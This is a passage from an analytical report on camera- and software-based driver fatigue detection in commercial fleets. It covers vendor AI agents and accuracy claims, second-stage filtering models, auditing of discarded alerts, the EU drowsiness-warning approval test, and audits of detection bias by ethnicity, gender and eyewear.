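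Vendors differ in how much of the process they automate. The monitoring-centre firm Optix and the camera maker Smart Eye have partnered to offer fatigue detection backed by human intervention (Gibson, 2026, *Optix partners with Smart Eye on fatigue intervention*). Motive's software agents can contact drivers and alert managers (FleetOwner, 2026, *Motive launches Agents to prevent fleet safety risks and downtime*). Isaac Instruments designed its new in-cab warnings to reduce the number of videos that managers review (Roberto, 2026, *Isaac aims to cut managers' workloads with AI*).

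### Netradyne's agents

Netradyne, a camera vendor in San Diego, launched a set of AI agents in June 2026. An agent here is software that carries out several steps of a task without a person starting each one. In its press release, Netradyne (2026) describes four:

- The coaching agent picks the drivers who need attention, using goals that managers have set, and prepares each session with the driver's history, main alerts and a plan for improvement.
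- The incident response agent assembles the video, crash reconstruction and driver history after a collision and sends them to the people who need them.
- The rewards agent sends drivers recognition for good driving.
- The reporting agent produces charts and summaries for company leaders.

The first two were available at launch, and Netradyne promised the others for the third quarter. In *Next-Generation Platform for Fleet Safety and Operations* (Akkarachittor, 2026), Netradyne's product chief argues that fleets already have plenty of information and that the bottleneck is follow-up, which still falls on safety staff. Managers would still hold the coaching conversations that only they can have.

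The Greyhound case supports only part of this argument. A coaching agent would probably have put the bus driver near the top of its list and prepared his coaching session, but his score had already ranked him that high. Netradyne's agents also depend on policies that managers write, and Greyhound lacked such policies.

None of the four agents is designed to reach a driver who is falling asleep now. A coaching session next week may persuade a driver to stop using a phone, but one with closed eyes at 4 a.m. needs a call or a relief driver that night. If a manager tells the agent to reduce speeding, a driver with one microsleep and no speeding may also rank below dozens of others.

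### Geotab and Teletrac Navman

Geotab, a Canadian vehicle-tracking company, goes further in removing the manager from routine coaching. Geotab (2026) argues in a June press release that its alerts are reliable enough for coaching sessions to go to drivers without a manager reviewing each one. Managers can then concentrate on repeated behaviour and the most serious incidents. Safety managers choose whether to turn on automatic approval, according to Geotab's product page.

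Fleets can also set rules that escalate repeated behaviour but close the matter without a manager's review if the driver corrects himself after the in-cab warning. This is reasonable for phone use, because putting the phone down ends the danger, but a driver who opens his eyes after a beep is still sleepy. Geotab's description of the rule does not exempt fatigue, so a fleet that uses it should add the exemption itself. Otherwise the record could omit a driver who nods off and wakes to the alarm several times a night.

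In November 2026 Geotab announced a fatigue detection feature, along with two-way audio, analysis of whether coaching works and privacy settings that change with the vehicle's location (Automotive Fleet, *Geotab Adds AI-Powered Driver Coaching and Fatigue Detection Features*, 2026). Teletrac Navman launched a driver-facing sensor the same month. The sensor tracks very small eye movements to find early signs of drowsiness (Raczon, *AI-Powered Monitor Aims to Catch Driver Drowsiness Earlier*, 2026) and works with a four-camera system that coaches drivers in real time.

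Neither company's main claims at the launch included an error rate. This is a serious omission for Teletrac Navman's sensor, because a sensor that warns earlier usually gives more false alarms unless its measurements are also better.

### What a figure of 99% leaves out

Several vendors do publish an accuracy figure.

| Vendor and date | Claim | Basis given | Share of drowsy episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
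| Netradyne, June 2026 | About 99% alert accuracy | None, with a note that results may vary | Not given |
| Geotab, June 2026 | Up to 99% accurate | 90-day pilot with one large US fleet | Not given |
| LightMetrics, April 2026 | 99.1% precision for drowsiness | Early customer deployments | Not given |

Netradyne's and Geotab's figures cover all kinds of alert together, so they can be high even if drowsiness alerts, which make up a small share of the total, are often wrong. Fatigue accounted for about one in 26 of the events that Seeing Machines' analysts confirmed. In a fleet with the same mix, 1,000 alerts would include about 39 for fatigue. If 99% of the 1,000 alerts were right, the ten wrong ones could all be fatigue alerts, and the precision for fatigue would then be only 74%. Geotab's figure also predates its November fatigue feature, so it may not apply to that feature.

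LightMetrics sells a second, larger AI model that runs in the cloud and checks every event its camera flags before a manager sees it. The company claims that the camera alone gives roughly 60 false alerts for every 1,000 genuine drowsy incidents, a precision of 94%, and that the second model reduces those false alerts to nine (LightMetrics, 2026).

The 99.1% precision is 1,000 divided by 1,009, which assumes that the second model kept all 1,000 genuine alerts. If it had discarded 100 of them, precision would still be 99.0% (900 out of 909), so a manager could not tell from this figure whether the filter had lost one in ten genuine alerts or none.

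### A second model for a Chinese logistics fleet

There is little independent evidence on how many real alerts a filter wrongly discards. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful evidence in *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection*. They used data from a large Chinese logistics company whose cameras sounded an alarm and uploaded a six-second clip when they detected signs such as frequent eye closure or yawning. They report that these alarms were often false, and they trained a second model to identify the real ones.

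The dataset contains 25,000 six-second clips from 4,851 vehicles, collected between April and July 2022. The clips include night driving, strong sunlight, sunglasses and face masks. Experts rated each clip on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, counting levels 7 to 9 as fatigue. The scale is meant for people to rate their own sleepiness, but here the experts judged how sleepy the driver looked.

The model first uses CLIP, an image model pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures, to convert each video frame into 1,024 numbers describing what is in the picture. Instance normalisation then removes whatever stays the same throughout the clip, such as the driver's clothes and the seat. Finally, a Transformer analyses how the numbers change from frame to frame and gives a probability of fatigue. Tracking these changes lets it distinguish a blink from a long eye closure. CLIP can also label behaviour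 such as eating or talking, which gives a reviewer some idea of why a clip scored low.

The researchers trained the model on 80% of the clips, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 10%.

| Test result | Older type of model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.657 | 0.892 |
| Clips sorted correctly | 62.8% | 84.0% |
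| Fatigue clips it recognised | 58.2% | 78.5% |
| Clips it called fatigue that were fatigue | 34.9% | 64.6% |

These percentages imply that about a quarter of the test clips showed fatigue. If the clips were a fair sample of the alarms, about three alarms in four were false. The share of false alarms could be higher, because Gao and colleagues also mention "over 2000" drowsy clips in the whole set, which would be as few as 8%. Software that called every test clip a false alarm would be right about 75% of the time, so 84% is an improvement of only about nine points.

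For every 1,000 alarms, the new model would remove about 645 of the 750 false ones and keep about 195 of the 250 real ones. That would save reviewers a great deal of work, but it would also discard more than one in five real alarms.

A second test used three levels, with the sleepiest drivers labelled "high-risk". Gao and colleagues emphasise that the model identified 72% of the 218 high-risk clips. It sorted another 50 (23%) into the "non-fatigue" group, which a filter would discard. The model labelled 354 clips high-risk. Of these, 156 were high-risk (44% precision) and another 119 showed milder fatigue, so more than three-quarters of calls based on the label would have reached a drowsy driver.

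The researchers chose the cut-offs between levels with the Youden index, which gives equal weight to the rates of misses and false alarms. A fleet should probably choose a more cautious cut-off, because missing a drowsy driver is far worse than taking a few seconds of a reviewer's time.

The results may also be somewhat better than a new fleet would get. Gao and colleagues divided the clips at random, with about five per vehicle, so some of the same drivers probably appeared in both training and testing. The older type of model scored 0.92 in an earlier paper with 1,632 training samples but only 0.657 here, which shows how badly results can transfer.

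The study could not measure what the original cameras had missed, because all its clips came from alarms. The 78.5% is therefore the share of detected fatigue that the second model kept, and the share of all fatigue would be lower. Gao and colleagues also do not report what anyone did after an alarm or how many hours the drivers drove, so a false-alarm rate per hour cannot be calculated.

### The arithmetic of a second check

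The hypothetical fleet introduced at the start had two real drowsy episodes in 1,000 hours, and its camera gave 1.8 true alerts and 20 false ones. A filter that keeps 95% of the true alerts and removes 90% of the false ones would leave 1.71 true alerts and 2 false ones. The last column of the table instead uses the rates implied by the Chinese test.

| Per 1,000 hours | Camera alone | Assumed filter | Filter like the Chinese model |
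|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts that reach the company | 1.8 | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| False alerts that reach the company | 20 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Precision | 8% | 46% | 33% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 86% | 71% |
| Clips to review for each real episode | 12 | 2.2 | 3 |

The gain in precision depends on the share of true alerts kept divided by the share of false alerts kept. For the assumed filter, this ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, so the company gets 9.5 times as many true alerts per false alert as before. For the Chinese model, the ratio is about 5.5.

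A filter can only lower sensitivity, because it never adds an alert that the camera failed to give. In the middle column, the loss is 0.09 episodes per 1,000 hours. For 342 trucks that each drive 50 hours a week, that is about 80 real episodes a year that no manager hears about.

Most fleets would still do better with the assumed filter. Without it, precision would be 8%, and a supervisor who cannot check the alerts may ignore most of them, as students did in the chemical-plant experiment, and miss far more than 5% of the real ones. Precision with the filter would still be only 46%, so the supervisor should get the clip with each alert.

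### Checking what the filter throws away

When software rejects a clip before it reaches a human reviewer, nobody watches it. This makes the reviewers' experience misleading, because they see a queue in which most alerts are real and reasonably conclude that the system works well. If a software update made the filter too strict, it would reject more real fatigue events, but a larger share of the alerts in the queue would be real and the fleet's fatigue count would fall.

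The remedy is to have people review a random sample of discarded alerts. In the invented fleet, about one discarded clip in 200 shows real drowsiness, so a sample of 50 would almost certainly mislead. A sample of 2,000 should contain about ten real cases if the filter keeps 95% of true alerts and about 39 if it keeps only 80%, a difference an audit would reliably detect. At 20 seconds a clip, the review takes about 11 hours. A fleet of 342 trucks would discard that many clips in six or seven weeks, while a small operator would need its vendor to pool clips from many customers.

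In such a sample, reviewers who wrongly accepted just 1% of the false clips would add about 20 false cases to the ten real ones. A second person should check every clip that the first accepts, as the US field trial's inspectors did. Mixing discarded clips with ordinary ones also helps, because reviewers then do not know which they are watching. The auditors should record which drivers the lost alerts came from, because a filter that keeps 95% of real alerts on average may discard nearly all of those from one driver.

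Auditing discarded alerts finds only episodes that the camera flagged. To find the ones it missed, people have to watch unflagged driving, which is much more work. The hypothetical camera misses 0.2 episodes per 1,000 hours, so a reviewer would have to watch about 5,000 hours of randomly chosen video to find one. In the night fleet, with 20 episodes per 1,000 hours, it would take about 500 hours.

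Reviewers can save time by running the detector again on stored video with a lower threshold and watching only the extra clips. In the earlier threshold example, this would find one more real episode for every 800 extra false alarms, or about four and a half hours of watching. But it finds only episodes like those the detector already recognises. Both searches would miss a driver who falls asleep with his eyes open, so the fleet still needs a smaller random sample, preferably weighted towards the hours before dawn.

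Both methods require the camera to save video of ordinary driving, and most of the Australian drivers the NHVR's researchers interviewed objected to continuous recording. Drivers would more easily accept short random clips saved without their names, with a promise never to use the clips for discipline.

### When a driver disputes a flag

LightMetrics says that drivers "feel unfairly flagged" over events that were not risky, and that managers spend hours on false alarms until both groups stop taking the system seriously. The company sells a product meant to solve this problem, so it has a reason to emphasize it. There is little independent evidence on how often drivers dispute a flag or how often they succeed, but the complaint matches what mine drivers told University of Utah researchers.

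Geotab claims, without naming a source, that more than 99% of commercial drivers regard dash cameras as critical to their protection, mainly because video can clear them after a crash. Even if the figure is right, drivers can value the road-facing camera and still resent being flagged by the one pointed at their faces.

When coaching is automatic and no manager reviews the clip, the flagged driver is the first person to check the alert. Drivers have good reason to object to correct flags as well as wrong ones, and several Australian drivers denied falling asleep until they saw the video. A manager therefore can't settle a dispute by relying on the driver's word or the vendor's 99% figure. Someone other than the driver has to watch the clip, ideally with a minute of video from before the alert, because a six-second clip may not show whether the driver was drowsy or squinting.

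Geotab's app lets drivers see their safety scores, and the company says its video gives them clear evidence of what happened. Neither Geotab nor Netradyne, in its June release, describes a way for a driver to contest a flag or correct a score. A fleet can add one with little effort by letting drivers mark a flag as wrong, keeping it out of their score until a person has reviewed it, and recording the outcome. Upheld disputes would also give the fleet a minimum count of false alerts for each driver and camera.

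## The European approval test and an audit for bias

Drowsiness warnings that manufacturers build into new vehicles must pass a test set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021). The regulation applies to cars, vans, trucks and buses that can exceed 70 km/h, and took effect for new vehicle types on 6 July 2022. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for Britain's vehicle standards agency, report that it has covered every new vehicle since July 2024. The regulation applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. No European regulation sets a pass mark for the cameras that fleets add to their trucks.

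The warning system must assess driver drowsiness from steering, lane position or other vehicle signals. A driver-facing camera is optional. The system must switch itself on above 70 km/h and work at least on multi-lane roads with visible lane markings, so it is of little use to city bus drivers.

Deans and colleagues interpret the regulation's privacy clause as a ban on sending the system's data outside the vehicle, so the approved warning does not reach supervisors. The add-on cameras that do alert supervisors need no approval. According to guidance on a related EU rule on distraction, a manufacturer can use the same camera for a separate fleet service that complies with data protection law.

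### How a manufacturer tests its own system

The manufacturer runs the test in a simulator, or on a road with a safety driver or other backup. At least ten people take part, none of them involved in developing the system. They rate themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale about every five minutes while the system records when it would have warned them. The Commission recommends muting the warnings so they don't wake anyone. Manufacturers may use another measure, such as brain activity or ratings by sleep experts watching video, if they can show it is equivalent.

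The threshold is 8 on the scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". A warning counts as correct if the driver's rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. A miss occurs when the rating rises to 8 or 9 without a warning, but the manufacturer doesn't count it if the test continues and the next rating falls back to 7. A warning at 7 therefore raises the score, even though a system isn't penalized for failing to warn at 7.

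To pass, the system needs either of two results:

- an average sensitivity above 40% across the participants
- a lower confidence limit for sensitivity above 20%, a calculation that penalises large differences between participants

The Commission lowers these figures to 35% and 17.5% for tests on an open road. It prefers the confidence limit, which it expects to favour systems that work equally well for all drivers, but the manufacturer can choose the average.

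An independent testing body, the technical service, then checks the manufacturer's file and may examine the raw data. It also runs at least one test that the manufacturer designed, in which the system must give a warning, and can repeat a failed run twice.

Ten people are too few to measure sensitivity well. If each has one drowsy episode in a simulator, the system passes by catching five of the ten. A system that caught only 30% of episodes in the long run would pass about 15% of the time.

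### One hundred drowsy drivers

Suppose 100 drivers reach level 8, each in a truck whose system just meets the pass mark.

| How the system passed | Drivers warned | Drivers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity, simulator | 40 | 60 |
| Average sensitivity, open road | 35 | 65 |
| Confidence limit, simulator, with 30% sensitivity for every participant | 30 | 70 |

The 40% is an average across drivers, so an individual driver's chance of a warning may be higher or lower. If the system warned 40 of 100 drivers every time and the other 60 never, the average would still be 40%.

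If 100 of 1,000 drivers are drowsy, a system at the 40% mark would detect 40 of them. With no false alarms, it would stay silent for the other 960 drivers, 60 of whom are drowsy. The chance that a driver is drowsy would fall only from 10% to about 6% when the system gives no alarm.

The Commission set a low pass mark so that manufacturers could reach it with "relatively immature" technology, mostly steering sensors. China's recommended national standard for camera systems requires a detection rate of at least 95%, but Deans and colleagues explain that in the test a robot performs behaviours such as closing its eyes or yawning in a stationary vehicle. Detecting a robot's closed eyes is much easier than recognising that a real person is struggling to stay awake.

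### No limit on false alarms

The Commission requires manufacturers to "avoid or minimise" errors but sets no maximum for false alarms, and neither pass criterion includes them. A system that beeped every five minutes would score 100%, although an approval authority could reject it under the general duty to minimise errors. The manufacturer must also exclude participants who never became drowsy, along with any false alarms they received.

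Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, recommends limits on false alerts. Its 2026 guidance, as Deans and colleagues describe it, allows one false drowsiness alert per two hours of driving, one false microsleep alert per 100 hours and one false sleep alert per 200 hours. It recommends a sensitivity of 40% for all three.

In the invented night fleet with 20 drowsy episodes per 1,000 hours, a system at the limit for drowsiness alerts would give eight true alerts and 500 false ones, a precision of under 2%. If all 20 episodes were microsleeps, a system at the microsleep limit would give eight true alerts and ten false ones, a precision of 44%. Euro NCAP gives truck buyers less help than car buyers, because its truck ratings had no formal test for driver monitoring when Deans and colleagues reviewed them.

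In March 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted 35 to none to adopt a regulation based on the EU one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*. A working group is drafting a revised version and has asked for a deadline of October 2028. Deans and colleagues suggest that the revision could include a limit on false alarms.

### Real roads and the off switch

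Little public evidence exists on how well approved systems work after sale. Deans and colleagues found no published accuracy results from a standardised test for any system on the market, whether factory-fitted or added later. The magazine What Car? drove six new cars around a ten-mile loop for *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025) and noted false distraction warnings, but it left out models that only prompt drowsy drivers to take a break.

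Surveys provide some evidence on whether drivers switch the warnings off. The EU regulation lets drivers mute them, but the warnings come back on each time the vehicle starts.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which?, January 2025 | 1,561 UK car owners | 32% had turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring |
| Brake, March 2025 | 2,016 car drivers | 7.4% had switched off the drowsiness warning |
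| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, September 2024 | 3,475 US owners of Subarus with a driver camera | 87% drove with it on most or every time |

The consumer organisation Which? and the road safety charity Brake, in *Choosing a new vehicle*, report very different figures for drowsiness warnings. Their figures for speed assistance differ by about the same factor, 46% against 10.9%. This suggests that the gap comes from their methods, such as whether the percentage includes drivers whose cars lack the feature, rather than from how people feel about drowsiness warnings.

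The Subaru figure comes from *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025), in which most owners say they keep the camera system on. The camera also monitors distraction, so the result doesn't show what they think of its drowsiness alerts.

Truck drivers may be less tolerant. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59% of more than 500 truck drivers did not use their assistance systems continuously, and 53% found the warnings and interventions distracting or annoying. About a third had received no briefing on the systems. The published results give no separate figure for drowsiness warnings, and much of the switching off involved lane keeping, which 56% had disabled.

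### Six models and about 2,000 faces

Steering-based systems do not look at the driver's face, but camera systems may read some faces better than others. On 27 November 2026 the EU-funded project ALFIE published an audit of this problem in *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* Researchers at the technology firm Catalink tested six models, five publicly available and one their own. They ran each model on the full camera picture and on the face alone, for a total of 12 configurations.

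The test set contained about 2,000 images from three public driving datasets, half showing alert drivers and half showing drowsy ones. Five people labelled each driver's perceived ethnicity, perceived gender, glasses and facial hair. The researchers compared the groups by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines sensitivity and precision and is low if either is low. They counted a gap only if a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels, showed that chance would rarely produce one as large.

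| Trait | Configurations with a significant gap | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ethnicity | 12 of 12 | African and Middle Eastern drivers most often among the worst served |
| Facial hair | 11 of 12 | Better detection of bearded drivers in 9 |
| Glasses | 10 of 12 | Worse detection of glasses wearers in 9 |
| Perceived gender | 8 of 12 | Better detection of men in 7 |

The gap between the ethnic groups with the best and worst results ranged from 27 to 42 points. A shortage of test images does not fully explain the gap, because the Middle Eastern group was one of the largest. One model missed 31% of drowsy women but 15% of drowsy men, a difference that could not be seen in its overall accuracy.

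Catalink's researchers suspect that the models learned patterns unrelated to tiredness, since a beard does not make sleepiness easier to see. Sex may also contribute, because nearly all bearded drivers are men and most of the models detected drowsiness better in men. If most drivers from one ethnic group came from a single dataset, its lighting or camera angle might account for part of the ethnicity gap.

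The audit used still images, while a fleet camera can follow the eyelids over time, and none of the six models is a commercial fleet product, so the size of the gaps cannot be applied to Guardian or Netradyne. The audit is still a good reason to ask those vendors for results by group, especially since Catalink's researchers found that bias is often acknowledged in the literature but rarely measured.

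The researchers propose their own model, Custom Drowsy, which changes what the model learns instead of using a more complex design. But all six models, including this one, had an ethnicity gap of at least 27 points, so it cannot have solved the problem. The researchers also advise judging fairness together with performance. When they ranked the models by average fairness score, the top two were close to random guessing, which fails every group about equally.

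Earlier work reached similar conclusions. *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019) tested models trained on public datasets on a more representative set of faces. Models trained on two of the datasets were 50% accurate, no better than chance. Models trained on a third dataset seemed to do well but failed systematically for certain groups. The study recommends balanced training data and testing in the countries where drivers will use the system.

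*Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), a review of the field, found that researchers often do not report participants' ethnicity, and that only 47% of studies that monitored drivers' faces or behaviour reported including glasses wearers. The EU test requires participants to match the vehicle's intended drivers and the manufacturer to report participants' demographics, but Deans and colleagues note that it does not explicitly require a range of faces or eyewear. If one driver in ten belongs to a group that the camera reads badly, a random panel of ten would include nobody from that group about 35% of the time.

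### Glasses, sunlight and drivers the camera cannot read

Differences between drivers also appear on real roads. In 2010 Friedrichs and Yang, in *Camera-based Drowsiness Reference for Driver State Classification under Real Driving Conditions*, analysed 90 hours of driving by 23 people, eight of whom wore glasses. Mercedes-Benz supported the work, and the eye tracker came from Seeing Machines. Unlike the prototype in the US field trial, this tracker worked with glasses. It gave usable data for 70 to 90% of most drives, but for about 60% with some glasses wearers.

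Friedrichs and Yang concluded that camera detection works very well for some drivers and poorly for others. Reflections on glasses and low sun behind the driver spoiled the signal. Blinking differed so much between people that they had to compare each driver with his own first 15 minutes, assuming he was awake then. This is risky for a night driver who starts the shift tired. Their neural network, trained to sort the recordings into awake, questionable and drowsy, was right 82.5% of the time overall, but only 62.6% for the drowsy class.

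Suppliers told Deans and colleagues that their systems now handle sunglasses, facial hair and masks better, although making them work for everyone is still difficult. The specifications of one add-on device, the RVS-350, exclude people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. The last exclusion would rule out many experienced truck drivers.

### When the quietest drivers are the ones the camera misses

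An average detection rate can hide poor detection for one group of drivers when that group is small or the camera works very well for everyone else. Suppose a company has 100 drivers, each with ten drowsy episodes a year, and its camera catches 95% of episodes for 90 of them and 5% for the other ten. The average detection rate is 86%.

| In one year | 90 drivers the camera reads well | 10 drivers it reads badly | Whole fleet |
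|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy episodes | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Alerts | 855 | 5 | 860 |
| Missed episodes | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Alerts per driver | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |

The vendor could truthfully report a sensitivity of 86%, even though the ten drivers account for two-thirds of the missed episodes. On the supervisor's screen, these ten look like the most alert drivers in the company. A supervisor who compares drivers by number of alerts might give them the night runs, and coaching software that ranks drivers by events would put them at the bottom of its list.

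The camera can also make the opposite error and mistake a driver's narrow eyes or reflective lenses for sleep. That driver will then get more calls and forced breaks than his colleagues for the same driving, and his supervisor may learn to dismiss his alerts, including the true ones.

A supervisor should therefore respond to every alert with the same care but decide separately for each driver how far to trust an absence of alerts. The most direct check is to have each driver close his eyes for two seconds in a parked truck, wearing his usual glasses, once in daylight and once in the dark. Many cameras work only above a set speed, so the vendor would need to provide a test mode. The company can do this without recording anyone's ethnicity. The test would identify a camera that cannot detect the driver's eyes, but it could miss one that detects a deliberate closure and not slowly drooping lids.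 To find that problem, the company would have to review a sample of each driver's unflagged video from the early morning.

If the camera fails the check and adjusting it does not help, the company can move the driver to day work or have someone phone him at set times during the night. A newer truck's factory-fitted steering warning would still work for him because it doesn't depend on his face, but it may miss 60 drowsy drivers in 100 and it warns only the driver.
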